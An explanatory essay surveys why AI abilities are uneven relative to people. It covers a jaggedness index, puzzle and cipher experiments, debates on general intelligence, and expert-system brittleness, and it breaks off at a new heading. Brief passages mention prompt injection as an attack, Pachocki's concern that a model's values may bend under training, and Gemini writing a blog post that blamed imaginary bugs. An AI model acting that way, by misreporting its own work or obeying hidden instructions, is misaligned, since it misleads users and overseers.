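Because the factors multiply, a model may stay weak at a task that a computer can check perfectly if no company trains it on that task. The summary's example is chess, which GPT-4 played better than earlier models, perhaps because its training data included much more chess and not because it was more intelligent in general. The formula can't be used for calculations, since its factors have no units, but it does imply that if people find two tasks equally hard and a computer can check them equally well, models should be better at the one that companies have trained them on.

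Toner's third source of jaggedness is the presence of an adversary. When a scientist uses AI with her students, nobody is trying to make the system fail. A service on the open web has to deal with hackers, and an army faces an enemy with every incentive to sabotage its AI. One common attack is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. The same model can therefore be reliable enough for a laboratory but far too unreliable for a battlefield, even if the work looks equally hard.

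The last source of unevenness is physical work. Toner observes that many people now define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, which is already a very jagged standard because it leaves out physical ones. Some jobs mix the two. An event planner can do most of the job at a computer but still benefits from walking through the venue. Physical tasks also differ in how well they suit robots. Some materials research suits them well, because a machine can mix a powder or liquid and measure its properties automatically. Toner's husband does chemistry experiments that suit them less well, because he has to build parts, find out that they don't quite work and build others.

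Slow feedback alone isn't enough to make AI jagged. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, writes in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. Curing cancer, by contrast, takes experiments on living bodies, which need years to respond. But those experiments are just as slow for human researchers. A delay that slows both will make progress uneven across fields without making AI worse than people at any of them.

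Missing feedback makes abilities jagged only if people have a way around it that machines lack. In Toner's examples they do, because the event planner has walked through many rooms and the grants manager knows whom to call. Engineers could erode these advantages by recording more of what such people know, giving machines bodies or finding new ways to grade the machines' work. Toner says that AI is probably already improving at many of these things, so her argument supports the moderate form and not the strong one.

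### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model in which one can watch a gap in abilities form. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of seventeen symbols: fifteen for the tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first sixteen symbols of each sentence give the starting layout, and each symbol after that names the next tile to move, until a full stop ends the game.

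He had a conventional algorithm solve a million random layouts, then trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in those solutions. He trained it from scratch and used no other data. Bhatia then tested the network on 3,000 new layouts. It made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of them, solved two more by a different route and failed on two. It can't have done this by memorising answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible layouts.

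Next, Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a stuck tile. When he gave it a board already in order, it again played a few moves and lost instead of ending the game. It had assigned its first missteps a probability above 97%, so it wasn't guessing.

The explanation lies in the million training layouts. Only about one in three million random boards is within twenty moves of the solution, so a random sample of a million would most likely contain none. The training data did include a million examples of the last move, because every solution ends with one, and the model made that move correctly at the end of nearly every test. But in training, nearly solved boards practically never appeared at the start, only after a long run of moves. A person would recognize a nearly solved board as the same easy problem in either position.

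Random sampling here left out the cases that people find easiest, even though it seems the fairest way to choose examples. Human writing may well have similar gaps, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows.

This is better evidence for Toner's kind of argument than for Chilson and Schwitzgebel's. The fault came from the selection of examples, and the same network would probably have solved easy boards if Bhatia had included enough of them. A gap like this is simple to fill once someone has noticed it. Knowing where to look was easy with one small puzzle, but nobody has a list of everything users may ask of a commercial model. Such a model does learn from far broader data, so any particular gap is less likely.

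Larger models have had similar trouble. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, written before GPT-5 came out, cites Apple research in which models trained to reason at length failed on classic problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The article takes this as proof that such models can't reason reliably beyond their training data. AI companies have replaced those models several times since, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

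### Traces of next-word prediction

Bhatia's model failed because of what its data left out. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues looked for weaknesses that come from autoregression, the task of predicting each word from the words before it. They compared language models to people, whose bad backs and love of fatty food reflect a mismatch between what evolution fitted them for and how they live now. Language models adapted to predicting the next word of internet text, and people now use them for many other things. The models are also statistical systems, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less.

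One good test uses a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding rule is simple and works equally well on ordinary sentences and nonsense, so a model that decodes sensible messages better than odd ones isn't just applying the rule.

This weakness persisted in o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, even though such training rewards right answers rather than likely ones. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues gave o1 shift ciphers, messages in Pig Latin, lists of words to reverse, and sentences in which it had to swap certain words with the ones before them. On the ciphers, o1 got 92% right when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable. It often beat earlier models, especially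 at swapping words, but it still did better on probable answers in all four tasks. It also tended to write more reasoning before giving an improbable answer, which suggests that those cases were harder for it.

A difference of 45 points is large on a task with a fixed rule, and it persisted through a major change in training. This supports the lasting view, as useful evidence that later training can build on habits from earlier training without erasing them. It is less clear how long those habits last. The result comes from 2024, and no retest on newer models seems to have appeared. If a system lets its model run code, the model can also write a short program to decode the cipher, and the program will work equally well on nonsense. The weakness could then remain in the model without affecting the system that people use.

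People have this habit too, to some degree. Proofreaders miss misprints because they see the word they expect, and a person decoding a cipher by hand will guess the end of a familiar phrase. Researchers would need to give people the same messages and compare the drops in performance before calling the effect unlike anything human.

### Minds made from human text

Language models learned nearly everything from human writing, so it may seem odd to call them alien, and Karpathy concedes much of this objection. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, he writes that people are involved at every stage: they wrote the text for pretraining, they curate the examples used afterwards, and engineers choose the mixture of problems for reinforcement learning. In his later essay, he calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but admits this contact is "muddled" because the models have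 learned from so much that people made.

But a model can sound human without having human abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as we do and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Toner gives an example in which even the outward likeness is partial. In a project called AI Village, which gives AI models computers and a goal, Google's Gemini sold merchandise online and then wrote a blog post about the experience, complaining of technical bugs such as a publish button that didn't respond. Nearly all of these bugs were imaginary. Gemini couldn't click in the right place and hadn't realised it. The complaint sounded human, but few people would have had that problem.

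The cipher results suggest another answer. If McCoy and colleagues are right, o1 did badly on improbable messages because it had learned from human text which strings of words are common. Although people wrote that text, predicting it is a different task from the ones they were doing when they wrote it.

The human influence may also weaken as other kinds of training grow. Pachocki describes attempts to give models good values by drawing on the well-behaved parts of their pretraining data. He warns that these values may not survive enough training on very hard objectives, because the model can learn to bend its decent-seeming thoughts to suit the goal. He is writing about values, and it is a guess that human patterns of ability would fade in the same way. Go offers some support for that guess, since AlphaGo began by learning from human games and AlphaZero, which trained without them, became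 the stronger player. Karpathy replies that Go is too simple and closed to tell us much about the messy real world.

Even so, a model that learned our concepts from our books may divide up the world more as we do than we would expect from its machinery, and experiments can test this. Karpathy guesses that in the long run "ghosts", his word for today's language models, may be to animals as planes are to birds. Airliners fly faster and carry more than any bird, but they can't land on a branch, and their makers haven't changed that because passengers don't need it. AI systems may likewise keep some of their gaps because users don't need them closed.

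## Whether unevenness exists apart from the comparison with humans

An airliner's inability to land on a branch looks like a gap only to someone comparing it with a bird. The jaggedness of AI systems may be similar, since we pick tasks that people do, score machines against how well people do them, and call the result uneven. If all the unevenness lies in that comparison, those who call it passing and those who call it lasting may disagree only about the standard of measurement, not about the machines. This section starts with the formula for measuring jaggedness because the comparison with people is part of it.

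### The jaggedness index

In January 2026 a team at Google DeepMind proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from a list of tasks and a human baseline for each, either average adults or experts. For each task they take the model's score, subtract the average human score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

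z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z of +2 means that the model did two standard deviations better than the average person, which about 2% of people manage if human scores follow a bell curve. Any z above 3 then counts as 3, and any z below −3 counts as −3. This clipping keeps one enormous score from swamping the others. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

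J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²] ÷ N )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the clipped scores. J is 0 when a model is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the formula with two tests and two of Google's earlier models. The first test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a fifteen-question contest on which the people in the baseline averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 in mathematics, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, which gives a z of −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores, or 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better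 on both tests but gained far more on the puzzles, so its J is lower.

| Model | Mathematics | z | Puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |
| Imaginary model with perfect scores | 15 | +2.50 | 100% | +1.57 | 0.47 |

The last row, an addition to their example, shows a model that gets everything right. Its J is still 0.47, because a perfect score in mathematics is further above the human average than a perfect score on the puzzles. To bring J down to 0 while keeping its perfect puzzle score, the model would have to get about three mathematics questions wrong. Part of what the index measures here is therefore a property of the two tests.

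The choice of baseline also affects J. The mathematics baseline consists of strong contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline consists of ordinary adults. If ordinary adults were the baseline for mathematics too, and they averaged one correct answer with a standard deviation of 1.5 (both figures are invented), both models would be more than eight standard deviations ahead in mathematics. Clipping would cut that to 3, and J would fall from 2.0 to 1.3 instead of from 1.5 to 0.9.

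How researchers group tasks can also change how uneven a model appears. Morris and colleagues consider lists of ten to twenty broad mental abilities, taken from psychology, and lists of practical skills, which can be far longer (one European catalogue contains about 14,000). They warn that too few categories may hide important highs and lows. For example, a model with z-scores of +3, −1, +3 and −1 on four tasks has a J of 2, which makes it very jagged. If a researcher merges the tasks into two domains, each with one strength and one weakness, both domains average +1 and J falls to 0, so the same model appears perfectly smooth.

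The index can still be useful, but a single value is hard to interpret without the list of tasks and the baseline used to calculate it. Morris and colleagues present their numbers as a demonstration of the method. They expect jaggedness to last even though J fell from one model to the next, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was relatively bad at. Two tests are far too few to settle the question. Showing a trend would require a longer series of models and many more tasks.

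### Smooth by definition

The average person scores a z of 0 on every task, and so has a J of 0, because z subtracts the human average. People are generally very good at recognising faces and very bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads, but a machine with exactly those strengths and weaknesses would count as perfectly smooth. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this, calling jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept and saying that models are jagged only insofar as their abilities differ from the typical human pattern.

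Colin Fraser drew AI as a star with deep gaps between its spikes, and in another drawing he showed human ability as a spiky star too. The Algorithmic Bridge connects this with the zoologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued early in the twentieth century that every organism lives in its own *Umwelt*, the world it can perceive and act on. A tick's world consists largely of the smell of butyric acid, warmth and hair. A creature's abilities seem complete to it because it doesn't notice what it is missing. If bats wrote about intelligence, they would treat echolocation as central and consider humans incompetent because they can't echolocate.

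There is a good argument that a set of abilities is even or uneven only compared with some standard, and the human standard is one of many. But it doesn't follow that jaggedness is unreal or that the dispute about its future is empty. Some animals safely eat mushrooms that would kill a person, but it is still a fact, and an important one, that those mushrooms are poisonous to us. Unevenness compared with humans is a relation of the same kind, and the transient and lasting views differ on whether it will disappear.

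The human standard also matters in practice in a way the bat's doesn't, because people built the roads, offices, forms and tools that AI systems now have to work with to suit human abilities. The Algorithmic Bridge describes much of our world as an *Umwelt* manufactured for us. A machine that lacks an ability most people have will therefore keep running into situations whose designers took that ability for granted.

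Jaggedness could therefore change without any change in the machines. If people stopped practising mental arithmetic, the human average would fall and every computer's lead would grow. The index would rise or fall depending on how the machine did on other tasks. This effect is probably small over a few decades, but anyone comparing values of J from different years would have to use the same baseline or measure people again.

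Individual people have uneven abilities too, as Morris and colleagues point out, which suggests that it is fairer to compare a model's unevenness with theirs than with zero. Suppose people's scores on two tests follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for two mental tests. About one person in 14 would then have a gap between their two z-scores at least as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 1.82, but only about one in 380 would have a gap as wide as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which was 3.01. The real baselines come from different groups of people, so this calculation is only an illustration. But if a model's J fell within the range of ordinary individuals, it would be odd to call the model jagged merely because its J wasn't zero.

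### A measure over all possible environments

If researchers could measure ability without referring to people, they could ask whether a machine's abilities were uneven in themselves. The most ambitious attempt at such a measure is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. The paper surveys psychologists' definitions, adopts the view that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expresses it mathematically.

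In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads, earning a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing one is best, but an intelligent agent would eventually notice if they weren't. Legg and Hutter want the range of environments to be as wide as possible because they regard flexibility as essential to intelligence. They observe that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. They therefore include every environment whose behaviour follows from a computable rule.

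There are infinitely many of these, so a plain average won't work. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following the principle known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but an intelligent agent should prefer the simpler explanation. The resulting measure of an agent π is

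Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) paraphrases the formula as the sum of an agent's performance across all environments, with simpler ones counting more.

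This formula doesn't refer to people, but it doesn't measure unevenness. It adds up an agent's rewards across environments, so an agent that earns 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another gets the same credit as an agent that earns 0.5 in both, if the two environments are equally simple. If we instead measured how much an agent's rewards vary from one environment to the next, every agent would count as uneven. For any program that makes no random choices, there is an environment that contains an exact copy of the program, uses the copy to predict the program's next action, and gives a reward only for a different action. The program earns nothing there, although a much simpler program could do well. If a computer could simulate a human brain, an environment could use the simulation to withhold rewards from a person in the same way.

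Human choices also affect K, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter have to pick a reference machine that fixes the language. A language with built-in commands for chess makes chess environments shorter to describe. If it shortens the description by ten bits, chess counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. The choice of language matters relatively little for very long programs, but environments with short programs get most of the weight.

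Nobody can calculate the measure, because no program can find K for every environment. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no real computer could run. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) tries to turn the idea into a usable test, and describes the original as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

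Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any single scale can rank all minds fairly, so they would have predicted the problem with the reference machine. They conclude that attempts to escape the human point of view either are hopeless or produce many arbitrary mixtures. Their objection is weaker against measuring one ability at a time, because that requires no weights.

### The quarrel over whether people are general

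Some researchers think mathematics shows that every mind must be specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) cites the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average across all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely.

A grid of nine squares, for example, can form 512 patterns if each square is black or white. A rule labels each pattern yes or no. Suppose a learner has seen the right label for 511 patterns and has to predict the last. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen, one with yes for the last pattern and one with no. Any prediction is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so every method of predicting, including a coin toss, averages 50% across the two rules.

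Any learner that beats chance on some rules must therefore do worse than chance on others, so every learner is uneven across the space of all problems. This unevenness is permanent and doesn't depend on human standards. But it is nearly irrelevant to the dispute about AI, because it applies equally to people, animals and simple devices. The problems people care about also aren't a random sample of all problems. Most possible rules for sorting the 512 patterns have no structure and would serve no purpose, and the theorems allow a machine to be worse than people at those rules but better at everything people actually do. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for nearly that. Their goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't.

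Their second argument is that a system that uses its limited energy on a few tasks should do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over many. They draw on biology, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best in any one. This is a reason to expect specialised AI systems to beat general ones that use the same resources. But machines and people don't use the same amount of energy. The Algorithmic Bridge notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas AI companies can build systems that consume gigawatts. A machine with that much more energy could spread it over many tasks and still outperform people at all of them.

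In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS", as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people think of themselves as general, but their intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he thinks people are terrible at chess because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves as a computer does. Goldfeder and colleagues later made the same point using the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever. They write that Carlsen is good at chess for a human, but that it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better.

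Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and Musk sided with Hassabis. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, because of the no-free-lunch theorems. He counted a system as general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

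Goldfeder and colleagues answered that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is beside the point, because real people have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that we feel general because we can't see our own blind spots.

The nine-square grid shows how both sides can be right. It has 2⁵¹² possible yes-or-no rules, or about 1 followed by 154 zeros, yet a person with pencil and paper could follow any one of them by writing out a table of 512 answers and looking up each pattern. This is the kind of generality Hassabis has in mind. LeCun's point applies to a picture with a million squares, where the table would be too long to fit in the universe. A person could then follow only the rules that have some regularity to exploit, which are a tiny share of the total.

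LeCun's sense of "general" is the relevant one for jaggedness, because jaggedness describes how well systems perform with the time and memory they actually have. In that sense people are specialists, so comparing a person with a machine means comparing two specialists. LeCun later belittled talk of superintelligence by pointing to the driving of 17-year-olds, a human yardstick that fits a little awkwardly with his view. He can reply that driving is useful whether or not the people who can do it are general.

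Hassabis's sense matters for the strong form of the lasting view. If brains and AI models could both learn anything computable, the strong form would have to rest on how much time, data or computing it takes to acquire the missing abilities. Neither side's argument shows how much that is.

### Scales for the difficulty of tasks

A more practical approach is to describe what a task demands instead of asking how well people do at it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for rating any question on eighteen scales. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover other things that make a question harder, namely how unusual it is and how much material it contains. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has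 no upper limit, though the guidelines group level 5 and above into a single category.

Zhou and colleagues rate the amount of material in a test on its own scale, to separate it from the abilities the test requires. Suppose an examiner sets ten easy additions and gives credit only when all ten are right. Someone who gets each addition right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time, though the test requires no better grasp of arithmetic than a single addition does. A conventional score would make this person look worse at arithmetic, while Zhou and colleagues would record the same demand for arithmetic and a larger amount of material.

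The researchers had a language model apply the guidelines to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, then tested fifteen language models on the questions and worked out each model's level on each scale. These levels can be used to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2. The method also avoids a drawback of some earlier ones, in which a model's results depended on which other AI systems took the test.

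Scales that don't depend on other AI systems can still depend on people. Zhou and colleagues took most of the abilities on their list from research on human psychology, along with work on animals and AI, and wanted the scales to be meaningful to human readers. They dropped some human categories that don't suit a language model, such as auditory processing. But a machine might have a useful ability that no psychologist has named because no person has it, and this kind of list would leave it out. Morris and colleagues raise the same concern about any list based on human mental abilities.

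Comparing levels on different scales raises a larger difficulty. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known test of understanding other minds might rate a 4, as might a logic puzzle on the scale for logical reasoning. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. In the puzzle, the solver has to say what follows about A and E if every A is a B, some Bs are also Cs, nothing is both a C and a D, and every D is an E. The correct answer is that nothing follows. Most children can answer the question about Sally by about age five, while plenty of adults would struggle with the puzzle. A machine at level 4 on both scales would have even ratings, but people would find its pattern of success peculiar.

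This shows that the scales measure something other than human difficulty. It also shows that equal numbers on two scales needn't mean equal ability, any more than 4 metres equals 4 kilograms. To say that a machine's reasoning is better than its social understanding, we need a way to convert between the scales. The jaggedness index does this using the share of people who can reach each level, but that reintroduces the comparison with humans.

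We can compare how much a model changes on each scale without converting one scale into another. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's levels for knowledge depended mostly on its size. Its levels for logical and quantitative reasoning, abstraction and, to their surprise, understanding other minds rose when developers trained it to reason at length before answering. The models are now old, but the finding illustrates a kind of unevenness that doesn't depend on how good people are, because one training method raised some of a model's abilities much more than others.

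Unevenness in progress exists apart from the comparison with humans, at least for a given list of abilities. Unevenness in a finished system is harder to define without that comparison, because it requires a common measure for unlike abilities, and the human range is the most convenient one found so far.

### Better than people at everything, and still uneven

The human range stops being a convenient measure once a machine exceeds it. In One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick asks why it should matter that an AI is relatively bad at running a vending machine if it is still better than any human. One possible answer is that it doesn't matter and that jaggedness will have ended. The jaggedness index appears to support this answer only because of the clipping.

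Consider a machine that competes with people at two tasks and improves over time.

| z-scores on the two tasks | Spread without clipping | Scores after clipping | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 1.5 | +2 and −1 | 1.5 |
| +6 and +1 | 2.5 | +3 and +1 | 1.0 |
| +6 and +4 | 1.0 | +3 and +3 | 0 |

Between the first row and the second, the machine becomes better than the average person at both tasks, and the true spread of its abilities rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The clipped index J falls from 1.5 to 1.0, so a researcher who looked only at J would conclude that the abilities were evening out. In the last row J is 0, which would normally mean that the abilities are perfectly even, but they are still two standard deviations apart. A falling J therefore can't show by itself that abilities are evening out. The researcher also has to check how many scores have reached the ceiling.

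Morris and colleagues know that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a meaningful human level, such as the best 1% or 0.1% of people, which would put it at about 2.3 or 3.1. Removing the ceiling wouldn't solve the problem, because standard deviations lose their meaning at very high scores. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in a billion reaches +6, or eight people alive today. One would expect to find nobody at +7, so a score of +9 wouldn't correspond to any real person's performance.

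Many tests also have a ceiling of their own. In the example with the two Gemini models, a perfect score corresponds to only +2.50 in mathematics and +1.57 on the puzzles, so no model could reach the limit of 3. As models approach perfect scores on these tests, J must approach 0.47, whatever else is true of the models. To detect unevenness above the human range, researchers need tasks on which it is always possible to do better, and a unit that remains meaningful above that range.

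Chess has such a unit, the Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. The scale extends beyond the best human because programs can play each other. But it works only for contests, and a program's 400-point lead in chess doesn't measure how good it is at planning events.

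Ability could also be measured by its distance from perfection. A program that never makes a losing move has no room to improve, however badly people play the game. This standard needs no human baseline, but people know what perfect play looks like only for fairly simple games, and there is no perfect way to plan an event. The scales of Zhou and colleagues have no upper limit in principle, but somebody would have to write guidelines that distinguish level 7 from level 9 for tasks no person can do. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses sixteen of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, rates everything from 0 to 5.

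The most promising unit is probably cost. For each task, the cost of having a machine produce work of a given quality can be compared with the cost of having people do it. If the machine is 50 times cheaper at checking contracts but only twice as cheap at planning events, it is ahead at both and uneven by a factor of 25. This measure works well beyond the range of individual ability, because a team can often do what one person can't. It fails only where no number of people could do the work. It is still a comparison with people, and its value will change with wages and chip prices, but it describes the kind of unevenness that would have consequences.

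One such consequence follows from comparative advantage, the economists' principle that it can make sense to leave a job to someone who is worse at it. Suppose that in a day a machine can check 100 contracts or plan 4 events, while a person can check 2 contracts or plan 2 events. The machine is better at both. A firm with one machine and one employee needs two events planned every day. If the machine plans them, it has half the day left to check 50 contracts, and the employee checks 2. If the employee plans them, the machine checks 100. The firm gets far more done by giving the employee the task where the machine's advantage is smaller.

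Now suppose the machine could plan 100 events in a day, making it 50 times as productive as the employee at both tasks. If it planned the two events, it would have time to check 98 contracts and the employee could check 2, for the same total of 100 as before. Then it would no longer matter who did which task. The firm had a reason to give the events to the employee because the machine's abilities were uneven, even though the machine was superhuman at both tasks in both cases.

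Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a decent wage, though. In the first case the employee saves the firm half a day of machine time. If a machine costs $10 a day to run, the firm won't pay the employee more than $5, because it could rent another machine for half a day instead. Unevenness above the human level affects which work people do, but their pay depends on how scarce and expensive the machines are.

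In a related hypothesis, Morris and colleagues expect very jagged systems to work alongside people, who keep an advantage wherever the system is weak. A smoother system might have little effect on employment at first, then rapidly replace people across many kinds of work once it became good and cheap enough. They haven't tested this, but the example of the firm shows how the hypothesis could remain true even after the machine's weakest ability had passed ours.

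The order in which AI systems gain abilities could also matter above the human level. Morris and colleagues worry that AI systems could suddenly get much better at finding weaknesses in software, which could endanger power grids and banks before anyone had strengthened their defences. Suppose an AI system is better than every human expert at both finding and repairing such weaknesses, but finds a thousand in the time it takes to repair ten. None of its abilities would be below the human level, but the power grid's operators would still have 990 unrepaired weaknesses.

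## Brittleness from expert systems to deep learning

AI researchers complained about uneven machines decades before anyone proposed an index of jaggedness. They called the problem brittleness, meaning a sharp drop in performance just outside the conditions that developers built or trained a system for. Expert systems did well inside their domain and failed abruptly outside it, networks that learned to play video games later did the same, and language models have shown similar weaknesses. Supporters of the lasting view can argue from this history that the next kind of AI will probably be brittle too.

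### MYCIN and the cholera patient

An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge, usually as if–then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about symptoms, test results and suspected bacteria, matched the answers against its rules and recommended antibiotics. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, reports in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts on bacterial diseases.

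McCarthy then describes what happened if a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before that.

The mistake came from the limits of what MYCIN could represent. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but the program had no concept of illness or death, so no rule could compare how fast the drug worked with how fast the patient was dying. The program also couldn't compare one patient with another, so modifying it to learn from its cases would have been hard.

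McCarthy called such programs brittle for two reasons: they are hard to extend beyond their original scope, and they usually don't recognise their own limits. MYCIN showed only the first fault when a user named a bacterium that scientists had identified after the program was finished, such as the one behind Legionnaires' disease. It replied "unrecognized response", which was useless but fairly safe. The cholera advice was dangerous because it looked like any other advice from MYCIN.

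McCarthy didn't think every program needs common sense. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the same lecture, he told a questioner that MYCIN relied on the physician for common sense and that chess programs managed without any. A brittle system can be safe to use if the person using it knows where it fails.

### Two proposed cures

Douglas Lenat thought that people could type in the missing common sense, and he launched the Cyc project in 1984. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argues that when people's specialist knowledge fails, they fall back on more general knowledge and on analogies with other fields. A program could do the same if it held both what encyclopaedias contain and what they leave out because every reader knows it. One of the paper's examples, from McCarthy, is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was still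 alive and had heard the news, though neither sentence mentions this.

This knowledge could make a program less brittle. Suppose an expert system contains the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, then the patient has it. An ordinary expert system would apply the rule to everyone. Cyc would connect "asking" to its general knowledge of communication and memory, and infer that the patient might have misunderstood the question, misremembered, or lied, without anyone having to think of each exception in advance.

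In 1985, Lenat and his colleagues had to add dozens of common-sense entries for each new encyclopaedia article. They guessed that this would fall to about one entry for every ten articles after the first few thousand, and said they would rethink their methods if it didn't. They estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopaedia would take about 150 person-years.

The project far outgrew that estimate. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu counts 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Lenat had predicted, according to a passage from Liu quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, but this never happened. Cyc did have some practical uses. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes a company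 that was using it with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies.

Cyc's failure is weaker evidence about common sense than it seems. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence partly because it was a closed system. That secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check whether its rules had made it less brittle. Lenat never gave up on Cyc. Shortly before his death, he and Marcus proposed combining language models with a reasoner like Cyc, in which a person can inspect every step (*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, 2023).

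John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted programs to write their own rules. In his chapter "Escaping Brittleness" (1986), he turned to what he called classifier systems. As Frey and Slate explain, such a system applies a list of if–then rules, all at once, to messages about which features are present. Rules that lead to rewards gain strength, and the system creates new rules by recombining parts of strong ones. A rule can leave some features unspecified, so "Flee from large moving things" covers animals the system has never encountered, and a narrower rule can make an exception for cows. Holland hoped that the broad rules would give a sensible answer where no narrow rule applied.

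A book Holland co-wrote the same year, quoted in Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems*, promised learning without the brittleness of most expert systems. But classifier systems remained a small specialism. Frey and Slate tried one on the task of sorting 20,000 patterns into 26 categories, one for each letter of the alphabet. Such a test shows whether learned rules can handle new examples of a familiar kind, but not whether they can handle something nobody foresaw. Holland's broader idea, that machines should learn instead of following rules written by hand, succeeded mostly through neural networks.

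### Networks that play only the game they practised

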